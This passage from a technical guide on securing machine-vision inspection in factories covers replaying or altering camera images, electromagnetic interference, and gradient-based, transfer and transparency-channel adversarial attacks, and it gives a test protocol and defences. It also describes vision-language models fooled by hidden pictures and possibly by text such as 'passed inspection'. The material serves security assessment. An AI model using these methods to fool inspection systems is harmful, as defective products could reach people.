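The defence works better against an attacker who wants to pass many bad parts. By the formula, five false frames in a row would all go unnoticed about 0.07% of the time. This figure assumes that the attacker always uses the same width and cannot adapt to the width the unit requests, and that each frame's chance of going unnoticed is independent of the others.

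The last assumption fails for consecutive frames. Each requested width counts as valid for two frames, so an attacker who gets one false frame through has a 59% chance of getting the next one through. Peri and Wool saw this effect in their data, where undetected frames came most often in pairs. Allowing for the overlap raises the chance of getting five in a row through to about 0.7%, which is still low but ten times the simple estimate. If the first alarm stops the production line, fewer than one false image gets through on average. If the alarm is only logged, the attacker can keep trying.

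Capturing several views of each part, as at the Bosch station, also helps, because an attacker would have to replace every image that shows the defect.

A factory could probably improve on the car's results. A camera on a conveyor waits for a trigger, which may leave time to confirm the new width before each part arrives. The unit could then accept one width instead of two, which would cut the miss rate with eight widths from 23% to 12.5%. The station could also use more widths. Peri and Wool expect little benefit beyond three bits, which is reasonable when the attacker needs 52 frames. When one frame is enough, 64 widths would cut the miss rate to 3%, or to 1.6% if the unit also confirms each new width, and would remove at most 126 of the 1,936 columns. Engineers would have to check that the camera can change width between parts without missing a trigger, and that the model is still accurate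 on the trimmed images.

Another difference favours the attacker. Peri and Wool assume that the attacker can intercept the images but not the control messages. In a factory, both usually travel unencrypted over the same cable, so an attacker who can intercept the images can probably read the control messages too. Peri and Wool acknowledge that an attacker who sees the requested width can keep a false frame ready for each possible width and send the one that matches.

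They also assume that the attacker has no time to capture the current frame, alter it and send it on. At the frame rate they assume, the car's camera would take a frame every 50 ms. The verdict on the imagined conveyor has 380 ms to spare, so a computer placed between the camera and the PC could hold an image for 100 ms, change it and pass it on with the right width, and the verdict would still reach the gate in time.

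Spoiling a patch may also protect a factory less than a car. The attacker has to add an object that the car's model recognises, but causing an escape usually means hiding a defect, for instance by covering a scratch with a patch of clean metal. Clean metal looks much the same when its rows slip sideways, so a model that searches for scratches may find none. An anomaly detector would be more likely to flag the misaligned edges. Peri and Wool did not test this case, so a factory's risk assessment should not use the 87.5% figure.

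The random width therefore makes attacks harder on stations with older cameras, but it cannot replace authentication. Peri and Wool say an encrypted and authenticated connection would protect more fully but would be much more complex to set up.

### When a recorded image of a good part is enough

An attacker who replays a recorded image doesn't have to fool the model. PlaxidityX's *Hacking Automotive Ethernet Cameras* describes how the company's researchers replaced the live picture from a car's rear-view camera with a recorded video. The camera used a different protocol from GigE Vision. The receiving computer accepted any packet that carried the camera's hardware address, and the camera obeyed commands from any sender. PlaxidityX sells car security and tested only one camera, which it does not name, but Balluff's warning about its own industrial cameras describes much the same lack of protection.

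Replaying a recorded image would probably work on a production line if the station inspects each part from one fixed view, good parts look nearly identical, and nothing in the image identifies the individual part. Moulded caps and stamped washers often meet these conditions. The attacker can copy a suitable image from the unencrypted stream.

Constant replay can be detected because the station stops rejecting parts. The station in the earlier example, with DVQI's internal error rates and 1% defective parts, rejects about 2.6% of parts, so it has only about a 1 in 200 chance of passing 200 in a row. An alarm for unusually long runs without a reject costs little and needs no change to the camera. To avoid setting it off, the attacker would have to replay images only when a defective part passes, which requires knowing which parts are defective.

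Replaying a recording doesn't work when the image has to match the part in front of the camera. Circuit boards may carry serial numbers, and every floorboard has its own grain. A second camera may see the same part from another side, or a worker may compare the saved picture with the part. In these cases the attacker has to edit the genuine image. If the attacker knows where the defect is, copying clean surface over it may be enough.

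An attacker needs an adversarial image when even that edit would be too visible, or when they can't tell where the defect is. An adversarial image keeps the serial number, the grain and even the defect in view, but the attacker must usually alter each image in the short time before the verdict is due. The network link makes one part of this easier, because GigE Vision normally sends raw pixels, so even tiny changes arrive intact.

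To cause false rejects, an attacker needs much less. A recorded image of a bad part will do, and so may a garbled stripe.

An assessor should therefore try replay before more elaborate attacks. On a station isolated from production, a tester with permission can feed in saved images of good parts while defective ones pass the camera, and count how many of the images the station accepts without an alarm. If the station catches all of 20 false images, its true miss rate could still be as high as 14%, at 95% confidence. To show with the same confidence that the rate is below 1%, the tester would need to feed in about 300 false images and have the station catch them all.

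### Interference with the camera's circuits

An attacker can also change an image by aiming radio waves at the camera, without touching the network. The camera's wiring picks up the signal like an aerial and adds it to the picture. The PC then receives a false image from the genuine camera, so encrypting the link would not help.

How well this works depends on the type of sensor. CCD sensors are an older type that some industrial cameras still use. Köhler, Baker and Martinovic (2021), in *Signal Injection Attacks against CCD Image Sensors*, tested one in a GigE camera of a kind sold for industrial automation and quality assurance. A 100-milliwatt transmitter 3 cm away added barely visible noise that stopped software from reading barcodes. At the settings that suited the attacker best, the software read them in 1% of frames, compared with more than 99% at good settings without interference.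 At that power, the signal had no substantial effect from more than 50 cm away. Ren, Jiang and colleagues (2025), in *GhostShot*, inserted chosen patterns, including colour images, into the pictures of 15 commercial CCD cameras under normal light.

Most cameras now use CMOS sensors, which seem harder to control. Köhler and colleagues tried two, and neither was affected. In *Lightweight Detection of Electromagnetic Signal Injection Attacks on Image Sensors*, Zhang, Yang and colleagues (2026) did disturb some CMOS sensors, producing noise and coloured strips with 3 watts from 5 cm away, but they saw no strips at 20 cm. The power needed rises roughly with the square of the distance, so the same effect from one metre would need about 1,200 watts. They used bare sensors on a cable, which probably pick up more interference than a camera in a metal housing. For most factories, the threat is someone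 standing beside the camera or hiding a device there, and it ranks well below attacks over the network.

A factory can use simulated images, without a transmitter, to test how its model would react to an electromagnetic attack. In *A Simulation Framework for Electromagnetic Signal Injection Attacks on Image Sensors*, Zhang, Cheung and colleagues (2024) generate synthetic images that they found statistically indistinguishable from those of real attacks.

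Zhang, Yang and colleagues detect the interference using pixels at the edge of the sensor that a cover keeps permanently dark. If these pixels brighten, something other than light has reached the circuit. At the balanced setting for their main sensor, the method missed 2.7% of attacked frames and raised false alarms on 2.7% of normal ones. They argue that errors hardly matter in video because an attacker would have to fool 30 frames every second. A station that takes one image per part can't rely on repeated frames, and at that setting it would raise about 270 false alarms per 10,000 parts. Most cameras also don't give users access to these pixels.

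Köhler and colleagues propose a software-only check for interference. At random moments, the camera takes a frame with the shortest possible exposure. This frame should be almost black, so anything bright in it probably came from interference. In video, each check loses a frame of footage, but on a conveyor the camera can often run the check while it is idle between parts.

A station could detect a replay over the network by switching off its lamp in a randomly chosen gap between inspections. If it still receives a well-lit picture of a good part, the picture is false. The command to the lamp should travel on a separate wire, because an attacker who can read it would know when to send a black image.

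## Testing the inspection model with adversarial images

A factory can test how easily adversarial images fool its inspection station by making some and running them through a copy of its model. The tester has to understand how an attacker chooses the changes to an image, because a weak attack can make a vulnerable model look safe.

### Why small changes add up

The effect is easiest to see in a very simple model, which multiplies the brightness of each pixel by a weight and adds up the results:

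defect score = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + wₙxₙ

Brightness (x) runs from 0 (black) to 1 (white). Ordinary images store it in 256 levels, so adjacent levels differ by 1/255. Few people would notice a change of two levels.

To lower the score, an attacker darkens every pixel that has a positive weight and brightens every pixel that has a negative one. All the changes then push the score in the same direction, and together they can move it by:

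largest change in score = ε × number of pixels × mean absolute weight

Here ε is the perturbation budget, the largest change allowed per pixel. With 10,000 pixels, a mean absolute weight of 0.01 and a budget of 2/255, the score moves by about 0.78. If the station rejects parts that score 0.5 or more, a defective part's score drops from 1.0 to 0.22 and the part passes.

Random noise of the same strength barely changes this model's score because the effects of the pixel changes mostly cancel out. If all the weights are equally large, noise that moves each pixel up or down by 2/255 typically shifts the score by about 0.008, a hundred times less than the adversarial change does. This ratio is the square root of the number of pixels, so for a two-megapixel image it is about 1,400. A model that handles camera noise well may therefore still fail on adversarial images, and tests with generic image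 faults, like those at the Otokar cell, can't rule that out.

### How attackers calculate the changes

For very small changes to its input, a neural network behaves much like a weighted sum. The gradient, which engineers also use to train networks, measures how strongly each pixel affects the output, so it takes the place of the weights in that sum. Attackers usually calculate the gradient of the loss L, a number that grows as the model's answer moves away from the correct label y.

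The fast gradient sign method (FGSM) changes the image x in a single step:

x′ = x + ε × sign(∇L(x, y))

∇L is the gradient of the loss, with one value per pixel, and "sign" keeps only whether each value is positive or negative. Every pixel changes by the full budget in the direction that increases the loss.

Projected gradient descent (PGD) repeats the calculation with a smaller step, α:

xₜ₊₁ = clip(xₜ + α × sign(∇L(xₜ, y)))

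After each step, "clip" limits each pixel's total change from its original value to ε. PGD is usually stronger than FGSM because a network's gradient changes as the image changes, and PGD recalculates it at each step.

Both formulas make the correct answer less likely without making the model favor a particular wrong one. If the model distinguishes several kinds of defect, the attack may only change the label from "scratch" to "dent", and the station still rejects the part. To cause an escape, the attacker replaces y with the label "good" and subtracts the step instead of adding it.

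DeepFool has no fixed budget. It searches for the smallest change that alters the answer. In the simple model, that change is:

change to pixel i = −(score − threshold) × wᵢ ÷ (w₁² + w₂² + … + wₙ²)

If every weight in the example has a size of 0.01, their squares add up to 1, and each pixel has to change by 0.005, or 1.3 brightness levels. For a neural network, DeepFool approximates the model near the current image as a weighted sum, changes the image to the point where the answer should change according to that approximation, and repeats both steps until the network's answer changes.

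All three methods are white-box because the gradient depends on the model's internal weights. Computing one gradient takes roughly as long as three ordinary inferences. At the imagined station, inference takes 23 ms and each verdict is ready 380 ms before it is needed. An attacker with a similar computer would need about 70 ms for FGSM but about 700 ms for ten steps of PGD, which is too long to alter a live image. A graphics processor could make PGD fast enough.

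The attacker can also prepare a universal perturbation, a single pattern that fools the model on many different images, and add it to each image almost instantly. This attack is probably well suited to factories, because a station photographs near-identical parts in the same position.

### The STAR project's tests at Philips

STAR, an EU research project on trustworthy AI in manufacturing, ran an early test on real factory products. *Human in the AI loop via xAI and Active Learning* (Rožanec, Montini and colleagues, 2023) describes how the project attacked a model that inspects part of a Philips baby soother. The project used the Adversarial Robustness Toolbox, an open-source library that factories can also use for their own tests.

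Before the attacks, the model classified 93% to 98% of the images correctly. Accuracy fell below 30% under DeepFool, FGSM and PGD. NewtonFool, which lowers the model's confidence in its answer in small steps, reduced accuracy only to 84%.

The project then tried four filters that clean up an image before the model evaluates it. Three of them restored accuracy to 98% against DeepFool: feature squeezing, which reduces the number of brightness levels; JPEG compression; and spatial smoothing, which blends each pixel with its neighbours. The fourth, total variation minimisation, which removes abrupt changes between neighbouring pixels, failed. None of the four worked against FGSM or PGD. Training the model on adversarial images, known as adversarial training, worked best across the attacks.

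The difference between the attacks probably comes from how far each one moves the image past the point where the model's answer changes. DeepFool stops just past that point, so a slight disturbance can push the image back across it. FGSM and PGD use their whole perturbation budget and usually end up well past it.

Rožanec and colleagues don't give the budgets, and the earlier STAR paper they cite for details covers other products. In *Towards Robustifying Image Classifiers against the Perils of Adversarial Attacks*, Anastasiou, Karagiorgou and colleagues (2022) used 592 images of a decorative shaver part and 3,564 images of printed Philips logos. They ran ten attacks against small neural networks and also found adversarial training the most effective defence overall. In the two-class version of their test, the gradient-based attacks cut accuracy sharply on the shaver part but only slightly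 on the logos.

Anastasiou and colleagues used very large budgets. PGD could change each pixel by up to 0.3, or about 77 brightness levels, 38 times as much as in the worked example. They describe the resulting images as noisy, with altered colours. They call the visible effect of FGSM slight, which is hard to reconcile with their budget of 1.0, enough to turn any black pixel white. If the soother test used similar budgets, the model's accuracy of under 30% is weak evidence of how it would handle changes that a worker would overlook.

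Anastasiou and colleagues attacked each image after processing it, and for the logos the processing included thresholding, which turns every pixel black or white. An attacker on the camera link, by contrast, would have to alter the image before thresholding, which would then remove most small changes.

The good results against DeepFool may be due to how small its changes were. In the 2022 tests, DeepFool altered each image only a millionth more than it needed to fool the model, and feature squeezing kept all 256 brightness levels of an ordinary image. At that setting, the filter can only undo changes smaller than half a level. If the soother test used the same settings, many of DeepFool's changes were too small to survive in an ordinary image file, even without a filter.

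The result for adversarial training needs the most caution, because Anastasiou and colleagues appear to have tested the retrained model on adversarial images made with the original model. This measures how well the retrained model resists old attacks, but an attacker with a copy of the retrained model would calculate new images for it.

The STAR tests are therefore useful mainly as history, and their percentages don't predict how a station would perform today. The tests showed that inspection models trained on real products can fail badly under attack, and that a filter may stop one attack method but have no effect on another.

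### Later tests on fasteners, circuit boards and steel

*Adversarial Machine Learning in Industrial IoT* (Alsaidlani, Rashid and Aljabri, 2026) reviews 50 studies of attacks on industrial machine learning and notes that research often concentrates on individual attacks, defences or datasets. The later tests on factory parts are also hard to compare, because several don't report the attack budget or the model's accuracy.

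In *Evaluating the Impact of Cyberattacks on AI-Based Machine Vision Systems*, Tummala, Agarwal and colleagues attacked EfficientNet-b0, a common image classifier, which they used to sort screws, bolts, nuts and washers. They used FGSM with full knowledge of the model. Its accuracy and confidence both fell, but the conference abstract doesn't report by how much, or how large the changes to the images were. Heat maps of the image areas that most influenced the model's answer became visibly skewed. People still accurately identified the fasteners in the altered images.

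That is encouraging for stations where a worker checks the result. But it's easier to tell a screw from a washer than to spot a hairline crack, and workers mostly look at parts the model has flagged.

In *SHIELD-PCB*, Ghosh, Roy and colleagues (2025) also used white-box FGSM to attack a small network that sorts circuit-board components into 20 classes. They retrained the network on adversarial images and added a filter that discards suspicious ones. The test is incomplete because they measured accuracy only on the images that the filter let through, whereas a station on a production line still has to pass or reject the part in each discarded image. They also don't report the budget or the accuracy before and after the attack.

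In *Visual security defense for industrial inspection based on computer vision* (PLOS One, February 2026), Jiang, Yuan and colleagues attacked an object detector from the widely used YOLO family that finds four kinds of defect on steel. The table shows the detector's average precision, a score from 0 to 1 that reflects both how many defects it finds and how many of its detections are real. A detection counts only if its box overlaps the true one by at least half.

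| Defect | No attack | ε = 0.05 | ε = 0.10 | ε = 0.15 | ε = 0.20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Crazing (fine surface cracks) | 0.81 | 0.72 | 0.69 | 0.63 | 0.59 |
| Inclusion (trapped foreign material) | 0.85 | 0.82 | 0.79 | 0.75 | 0.72 |
| Rolled-in scale | 0.76 | 0.70 | 0.68 | 0.65 | 0.61 |
| Scratches | 0.88 | 0.85 | 0.83 | 0.80 | 0.78 |

If brightness runs from 0 to 1, the smallest of these budgets is about 13 levels and the largest is 51. Detection of crazing worsened most, perhaps because its fine, low-contrast lines are easy to disguise. The detector's performance declined steadily and didn't collapse as the soother model's had. However, Jiang and colleagues don't state which attack produced these figures, so the detector may be robust or the attack may have been weak.

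In a separate comparison, FGSM lowered the detector's average precision by 15.2% and Boundary Attack by 25.3%. The comparison gives no common budget for the two attacks, so it doesn't show which is stronger. Boundary Attack is a black-box method that uses only the model's final answers, so keeping the model secret may not be enough to protect it.

### Screw threads and the transparency channel

In *An Integrated and Robust Vision System*, Liu, Li and colleagues (2025) tested a modified YOLOv8 model that detects scratches, breaks and corrosion on screw threads. They shifted the colours of the whole image, placed high-contrast patches on important areas, or changed the image through its transparency channel, which some file formats, such as PNG, use to store how see-through each pixel is.

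In the table, precision is the share of detections that are real defects, and recall is the share of real defects that the detector finds.

| Attack | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.881 | 0.794 |
| Colour shift | 0.732 | 0.373 |
| Patch | 0.754 | 0.840 |
| Transparency | 0.017 | 0.128 |

Under the transparency attack, the detector missed 87% of the defects, and only about one in 59 of its detections was real. Liu and colleagues say that such attacks typically keep both the change and its opacity below 0.1, but they give no limits for the colour shifts or patches. Their formula for the transparency attack uses the model's output to adjust the change, so the attacker needs the model or at least its scores, which the colour shifts and patches don't require as they describe them.

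A second table in the same paper lists the recall without an attack as 0.958 instead of 0.794, though both tables give the same figures for the transparency attack. The collapse under that attack is clear with either baseline, but the effect of the patches is unclear. They raised recall if the baseline was 0.794 and lowered it by 12 percentage points if the baseline was 0.958.

Li and Zhang (2026) also report failures in a follow-up from the same university, *A Multi-Dimensional Vision-Based System for External Thread Defect Detection*. They found that a transparency attack made a newer detector, YOLOv13, both miss defects and raise false alarms, but they give no error rates.

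Jiang and colleagues explain a version of this attack that needs no knowledge of the model. The file's colour values contain one picture, and its transparency values make a different one appear when a person views the file on a white background:

visible brightness = opacity × stored brightness + (1 − opacity)

A pixel with a stored brightness of 0.2 and an opacity of 25% appears to a person as light grey with a brightness of 0.8. Software that ignores transparency passes the stored 0.2 to the model. In one example, people saw a screw thread while the model received a picture of a cat.

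The model judges the image it receives correctly, so this is a form of image injection. It exposes a fault in how the software loads files, and adversarial training would probably not help.

For the steel and thread detectors, the damage also depends on when the attacker introduces the false images. Jiang and colleagues mixed theirs into a YOLO model's training data, with eight false images for every two normal ones. They describe a "systemic collapse" in detection, but in their own comparison they report a drop of 14.6%, slightly less than for FGSM. An attacker who can replace most of the training images has little need for a hidden picture to ruin the model.

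Li and Zhang recommend removing the transparency channel before inspection, which works if the colour values contain the genuine picture. In the images that Jiang and colleagues made, the colour values contain the false picture, so removing transparency sends it to the model. Rejecting any file that contains transparent pixels is safer, and the station loses nothing because industrial cameras normally send only grey or colour values. The risk lies mainly in stored files, such as reference pictures and training images.

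### Vision-language models

Some factories may use vision-language models, which take an image and answer in words. Jiang and colleagues gave ChatGPT-4o, Kimi and DeepSeek-VL2 pictures that looked like a screw thread to people. The models instead described the hidden pictures, which included a puppy, a mushroom and a forest. Kimi's score for matching the correct description is the same with and without the hidden forest, even though Kimi described the forest, so one of the scores is probably wrong. Still, the descriptions leave little doubt that the attack worked.

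These are older models, but a newer one is safe only if the software that loads its images handles transparency correctly.

The study tested hidden pictures but did not test written instructions. Vision-language models can read text in an image, so words on a part or label might also influence the verdict. A factory can check this by photographing the same defective parts with and without a label such as "passed inspection" and comparing the model's answers. It should also try small or faint text that a worker might overlook.

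### Attacks without a copy of the model

A black-box attack estimates the gradient from the model's outputs or searches by trial and error, as *AgroPatch AutoStrike for adversarial patch attacks on plant disease detection models* explains.

Estimating the gradient one pixel at a time can be slow at a working station because it takes about one image per pixel. At one image every 300 ms, that is 50 minutes for 10,000 pixels and about a week for two megapixels, and the station would be judging the attacker's images instead of real parts throughout. The attacker also needs to see the exact score, not only "pass" or "fail".

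Other methods need far fewer attempts. Square Attack changes randomly placed squares in an image and keeps the changes that help the attack. Anastasiou and colleagues limited it to 100 rounds, which would take about 30 seconds at the imagined station. In their example from the shaver images, it altered the picture heavily but reduced accuracy only slightly. More rounds might have reduced it further.

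A transfer attack requires no access to the station's model. The attacker trains a substitute model on similar images, calculates adversarial images for it, and uses them against the station. This can work because models trained for the same task on similar images often rely on similar features.

The simple model shows how rough the substitute can be. Suppose all the weights are equally large and the substitute has the correct sign for a share p of them. The score then moves by:

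change in score = (2p − 1) × largest change in score

Keeping the model secret makes the attack harder but doesn't prevent it. If the attacker's substitute model is right about only 60% of the pixels, a budget of 2/255 still moves the score by 0.16, about 20 times as much as random noise typically does. Moving it by 0.5 would take a budget of 6.4/255 instead of 1.3/255.

Factories can unknowingly make transfer easier, because a station may use a public network design and an attacker can copy training images from the unencrypted camera link. Tests on factory parts provide little direct evidence of how well pixel-level attacks transfer between inspection models. The closest evidence comes from the retrained Philips models, which apparently resisted images made for the earlier models, so a factory should measure transfer on its own parts.

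### A test protocol for the factory

The tester needs a copy of the station's software on a computer separate from production. The copy should include every step from the arriving image to the verdict, such as resizing, filters, thresholds and rules. The table lists the runs that a thorough test needs.

| Run | How the tester alters the images | What it measures |
|---|---|---|
| Baseline | No change | Normal escapes and false rejects |
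| Noise | Random changes at the full budget | Whether the model fails even without a deliberate attack |
| White-box, towards "good" | PGD on defective parts that the station normally rejects | Escapes with full knowledge of the model |
| White-box, towards "defective" | PGD on good parts that normally pass | False rejects with full knowledge of the model |
| Prepared pattern | One universal perturbation for all images | Attacks that need no calculation during production |
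| Transfer | Images calculated with a substitute model | Attacks without access to the model |
| Queries | A black-box method with a fixed number of attempts | Attacks by someone who sees scores or verdicts |
| Defence | PGD recalculated with the defence in place | Whether the defence still works against an attacker who knows about it |

The last four runs should also go in both directions. For each direction, the tester calculates a success rate:

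escape success rate = defective parts that pass only after the attack ÷ defective parts that the station normally rejects

false reject success rate = good parts rejected only after the attack ÷ good parts that normally pass

Overall accuracy can't replace these rates. Of the Philips logo images, 76% show good prints, so a model that passed everything would be 76% accurate while missing every defect.

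An attack can also produce errors almost entirely in one direction. *Detection of AI generated images using combined uncertainty measures* reports an FGSM test on a model that separates AI-generated pictures from natural ones. At a perturbation budget of 0.05, the model's accuracy was 51%, close to chance, but the other reported figures imply that it labelled more than 93% of the AI-generated pictures as natural and only about 5% of the natural ones as AI-generated. At an inspection station, the same accuracy could mean that nearly all defective parts pass or that nearly all good parts are rejected.

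The tester should fix the budgets, meaning the most that any pixel may change, in advance and state them in brightness levels. Runs at 1, 2, 4 and 8 levels would cover changes that people can hardly see. The tester can photograph one part many times and measure how much its pixels vary to find out which of these changes would be lost in normal variation. An attacker has no reason to stay within any budget if nobody looks at the images, so the test measures the model's sensitivity but doesn't show the most an attacker could do.

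The tester should save an altered image in the format the camera sends before running the station's software on it. Saving it this way rounds the pixel values to whole brightness levels, which can remove very small changes. An attack that works only on unrounded values will not work over a camera link that carries 256 levels.

Testing with larger budgets also helps check the attack itself. A larger budget permits every change that a smaller one does, so a well-run attack should never do less damage when the budget grows. In the test on AI-generated pictures, PGD reduced accuracy to 35% at a budget of 0.01 but only to 41% at 0.05. This suggests that the attack missed the most harmful changes, which more steps or several random starting points might have found. A tester who sees this pattern should improve the attack before drawing conclusions about the model.

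For a station that takes several images of each part, like the one at Bosch, the tester should count results by part instead of by image. If an attacker could alter every view of a part, the test should alter every view too.

Defective samples are scarce, so the results will be imprecise. If an attack gets 30 of 100 defective parts through, its true success rate probably lies between 22% and 40%. Making several altered versions of the same photograph doesn't narrow this range much, because the versions aren't independent samples.

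Testing a defence requires an attack designed to defeat it. If the defence is a filter, the tester calculates the gradient through the filter and the model together. Filters that round values, such as JPEG compression, can make the gradient zero or misleading, and PGD then fails even though the model is no safer. The tester can calculate the gradient using a smooth approximation of the filter, or switch to a black-box method. If the black-box method does more damage than PGD at the same budget, the gradient is probably misleading.

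The attacks in the soother test were apparently not designed to get past the filters. The filters still failed against FGSM and PGD, and an attack designed to defeat them would be at least as strong. Their success against DeepFool is less certain to hold, because a slightly larger change to the images might have been enough to get past them.

If the model has had adversarial training, the tester uses the retrained model to make new images. If the station has a detector for altered images, an attack succeeds only if it changes the verdict without raising an alarm, so the tester has to design each image to do both. If the detector raises an alarm on an unaltered good part and the station removes that part, it counts as a false reject.

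Before the test, the factory should set a pass condition, such as a maximum escape success rate at four brightness levels across all runs. It should repeat the test whenever it retrains the model or changes a threshold, because either change can make the station easier to fool without affecting its accuracy on normal images.

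## Training sturdier models and screening for altered images

A factory whose model fails these tests can retrain it to resist altered images, or add a second model that checks images for tampering before the first one inspects the part. Both methods stop some attacks but add errors on ordinary images.

### Training against the worst case

Ordinary training adjusts a model's weights to lower its average loss on the training images. Adversarial training lowers the loss on the worst version of each image that an attacker could make within the perturbation budget:

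choose θ to minimise the average of [ max L(x + δ, y; θ) ], where δ changes no pixel by more than ε

Here θ stands for the model's weights and δ for the attacker's change to the image x. As before, L is the loss, y the correct label and ε the budget. The computer works through this in a loop:

1. It takes a batch of training images with their correct labels.
2. It runs PGD against the current model to find a harmful change to each image.
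3. It adjusts the weights to lower the loss on the altered images, and often on the originals too.
4. It takes the next batch and attacks the updated model.

A factory that makes adversarial images only once skips the fourth step, so its model learns to resist old attacks but may not resist new ones.

The simple model that adds up weighted pixels shows why this training costs accuracy. Suppose that defective and good parts differ on average by dᵢ in pixel i, and that each weight has the right sign. If an attacker lowers the scores of defective parts and raises those of good ones, the average gap between them is:

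gap under attack = sum of |wᵢ| × (|dᵢ| − 2ε)

A pixel widens this gap only if the difference is more than twice the budget. With a budget of 8 brightness levels, adversarial training pushes the model to ignore differences of less than 16 levels, and a hairline crack or a light stain may be fainter than that. A similar trade-off applies to neural networks, though they combine pixels in more complicated ways. A factory should therefore train with the smallest budget that covers the attacks it needs to resist.

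Adversarial training also takes longer. With ten PGD steps per image, a common setting, it needs 11 gradient calculations where ordinary training needs one. A one-hour training run becomes about 11 hours, and the factory needs this extra time whenever it retrains. If the model's design is the same, it runs as fast as before, so the cycle time doesn't change.

Adversarial training gives no guarantee against stronger attacks. Randomised smoothing runs the model on many noisy copies of an image and can give a statistical guarantee for changes up to a certain size. But *Randomized Smoothing Meets Vision-Language Models* (2025) puts the number at tens or hundreds of thousands. At 23 ms each, 10,000 copies would take almost four minutes per part.

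Adversarial training can also put a company's other inspection stations at risk. *Defense That Attacks* (2025) found that adversarial images made with an adversarially trained model fool other models more often than images made with an ordinary model. An attacker who stole the retrained model from one station could use it to attack stations that still run ordinary models.

### Why anomaly detectors are harder to protect

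An anomaly detector trains only on images of good parts. Adversarial training can teach it to accept altered images of good parts, but the training includes no images of defects that an attacker has disguised, which are the ones that let defective parts pass inspection.

Researchers usually measure these detectors by AUROC, the chance that a randomly chosen defective part gets a higher defect score than a randomly chosen good one. The AUROC is 100% for a perfect detector and 50% for guessing. In the tests below, the attacker raises the scores of good parts and lowers those of defective ones, so the AUROC can fall far below 50%.

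*PatchGuard* (Nafez, Koochakian and colleagues, 2025) tested PatchCore on MVTec AD, a public collection of photographs of 15 kinds of products and materials. PatchCore's AUROC fell from 99.1 to 3.9 under PGD with a budget of 8 levels. Adversarial training raised the score under attack only to 14.3 and lowered the score on ordinary images to 92.3. Five other detectors also scored below 27 under attack after adversarial training.

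### Artificial defects and repaired features

PatchGuard makes artificial defects in pictures of good parts. It first uses a general-purpose image network to find the area that probably shows the product. It then picks a point there, draws a tilted rectangle measuring 5% to 30% of the image's width and height around it, and distorts the pixels inside. Because the location of the damage is known, the model can be trained to mark it as well as to reject the part. Training applies PGD attacks to both the good and the damaged images.

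PatchGuard also changes how the model combines evidence. Its network, a vision transformer, divides the image into small patches and computes how much each patch should draw on the others. The training penalises the network for relying on only a few patches. This raised the AUROC on attacked MVTec AD images from 60.7 to 71.1 and lowered it by about one point on ordinary images.

Mirzaei, Nafez and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating Spurious Negative Pairs for Robust Industrial Anomaly Detection*, make artificial defects by applying at least two harsh distortions, such as blurring, cutting out or shuffling pieces of an image. A separate model checks each result, and the program tries again if the image still looks like a good part. Using these defects raised the score of their detector, COBRA, from 57.6 to 89.1 on ordinary images and from 10.8 to 75.1 under attack.

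The "spurious negative pairs" in the title come from contrastive learning, a training method that pulls two versions of the same image together in the model's internal representation and pushes different images apart. It also pushes images of good parts away from each other, which doesn't help separate them from defects. COBRA adds a term that pushes each good image away from its own damaged copy. With standard contrastive learning alone, the detector reached only 76.4 on ordinary images and 58.7 under attack.

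A third approach avoids retraining the main network. *Adversarially Robust Few-Shot Anomaly Detection with Vision Foundation Models* (Khan and Krawczyk, 2025) starts from DINOv2, a large network that has already learned general features from many images. Like PatchCore, the detector measures the distance from each patch of a new image to stored features, but it needs only one to eight good parts. To protect the detector, Khan and Krawczyk train a small extra network that restores altered features to what they would have been without the attack. They also run the detector on eight slightly shifted versions of the image and take the median result, because an attacker's changes work best when they line up with the patches.

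The table gives AUROC on MVTec AD and on VisA, a similar collection with 12 kinds of product. The few-shot rows use four good parts. The attacked score for the protected version is the lower of its scores under ordinary PGD and under an attack designed to get past the protection.

| Detector | Budget in levels | MVTec AD, ordinary | MVTec AD, attacked | VisA, ordinary | VisA, attacked |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
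| PatchCore | 8 | 99.1 | 3.9 | 95.1 | 1.7 |
| PatchCore with adversarial training | 8 | 92.3 | 14.3 | 88.4 | 10.8 |
| PatchGuard | 8 | 88.1 | 71.1 | 88.5 | 74.3 |
| COBRA | 2 | 89.1 | 75.1 | 75.2 | 73.8 |
| Few-shot, unprotected | 8 | 97.5 | 25.8 | 91.2 | 24.9 |
| Few-shot, protected | 8 | 97.7 | 67.1 | 89.5 | 61.8 |

COBRA's scores under attack are not comparable with the others because its budget was a quarter of theirs. Nafez and Mirzaei and their colleagues used 1,000 PGD steps, while Khan and Krawczyk used 20. Khan and Krawczyk also had to attack through a stand-in network that estimates the distances, because the real calculation gives a poor gradient. A better attack might lower their scores further.

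Small differences in score between methods mean little, because rerunning the same method can give different results. When Khan and Krawczyk reran PatchGuard on MVTec AD, it scored 92.7 on ordinary images and 68.3 under attack. One score was a few points above the original figure and the other was a few points below.

Scores also vary widely between products, so a factory can't rely on averages and has to test its own part. COBRA scored 99.5 under attack on metal grids but 36.4 on screws. On carpet it scored 60.7 on ordinary images and 84.9 under attack. A well-run attack can't raise the score, because the attacker could do more harm by leaving the images alone.

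Performance on ordinary images matters most for a working line, and a detector with an AUROC of 88 can miss many defects. If the anomaly scores of good and defective parts follow bell curves of equal width, and the factory sets the threshold to reject 5% of good parts, a detector with PatchCore's AUROC of 99.1 would miss about 4% of defects. The protected few-shot detector, at 97.7, would miss about 12%, and PatchGuard, at 88.1, would miss about 49%, even without an attack.

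That threshold is hard to set at a new station. *FLASH* (2026) notes that benchmarks mostly use thresholds based on real defects, which a new station doesn't have yet. Benchmark photographs are also unusually tidy. When *Visual Prompting Meets Feature Reconstruction-Based Anomaly Detection with Dual-Teacher Supervision* (2026) replaced the backgrounds in MVTec AD with random textures, scores fell by between 1.7 and 16 points. A station with a fixed camera and a plain belt should see a smaller drop.

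The few-shot method keeps most of its accuracy on ordinary images, so it looks the most practical of the three. Its main drawback is speed. If the eight versions run one after another, inference at the imagined station grows from 23 ms to 184 ms, leaving 219 ms to spare instead of 380 ms. Some stations may not need the shifted versions. Under ordinary PGD on MVTec AD, the extra network alone scored 78.4, slightly better than the full method's 76.2. The shifts mainly helped locate the defect. Khan and Krawczyk don't report how well the extra network alone withstands an attack designed against it, so a factory would have to test that first.

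A larger network is not necessarily safer either. The smallest of three DINOv2 versions resisted the attack best, by six points or more.

### Screening images before inspection

Screening does not change the inspection model. Another model first checks the image for tampering, and the inspection model judges the part only if the image passes.

In *Machine Beats Machine*, Rožanec, Papamartzivanos and colleagues (2022) tested whether various algorithms could separate altered images from originals. They used 1,194 images of the decorative part of a Philips shaver, some of which they had altered with PGD. They described each image in three ways: by the features that a general-purpose network extracts, by a count of its grey levels, and by its structural similarity (SSIM) to a plain white picture.

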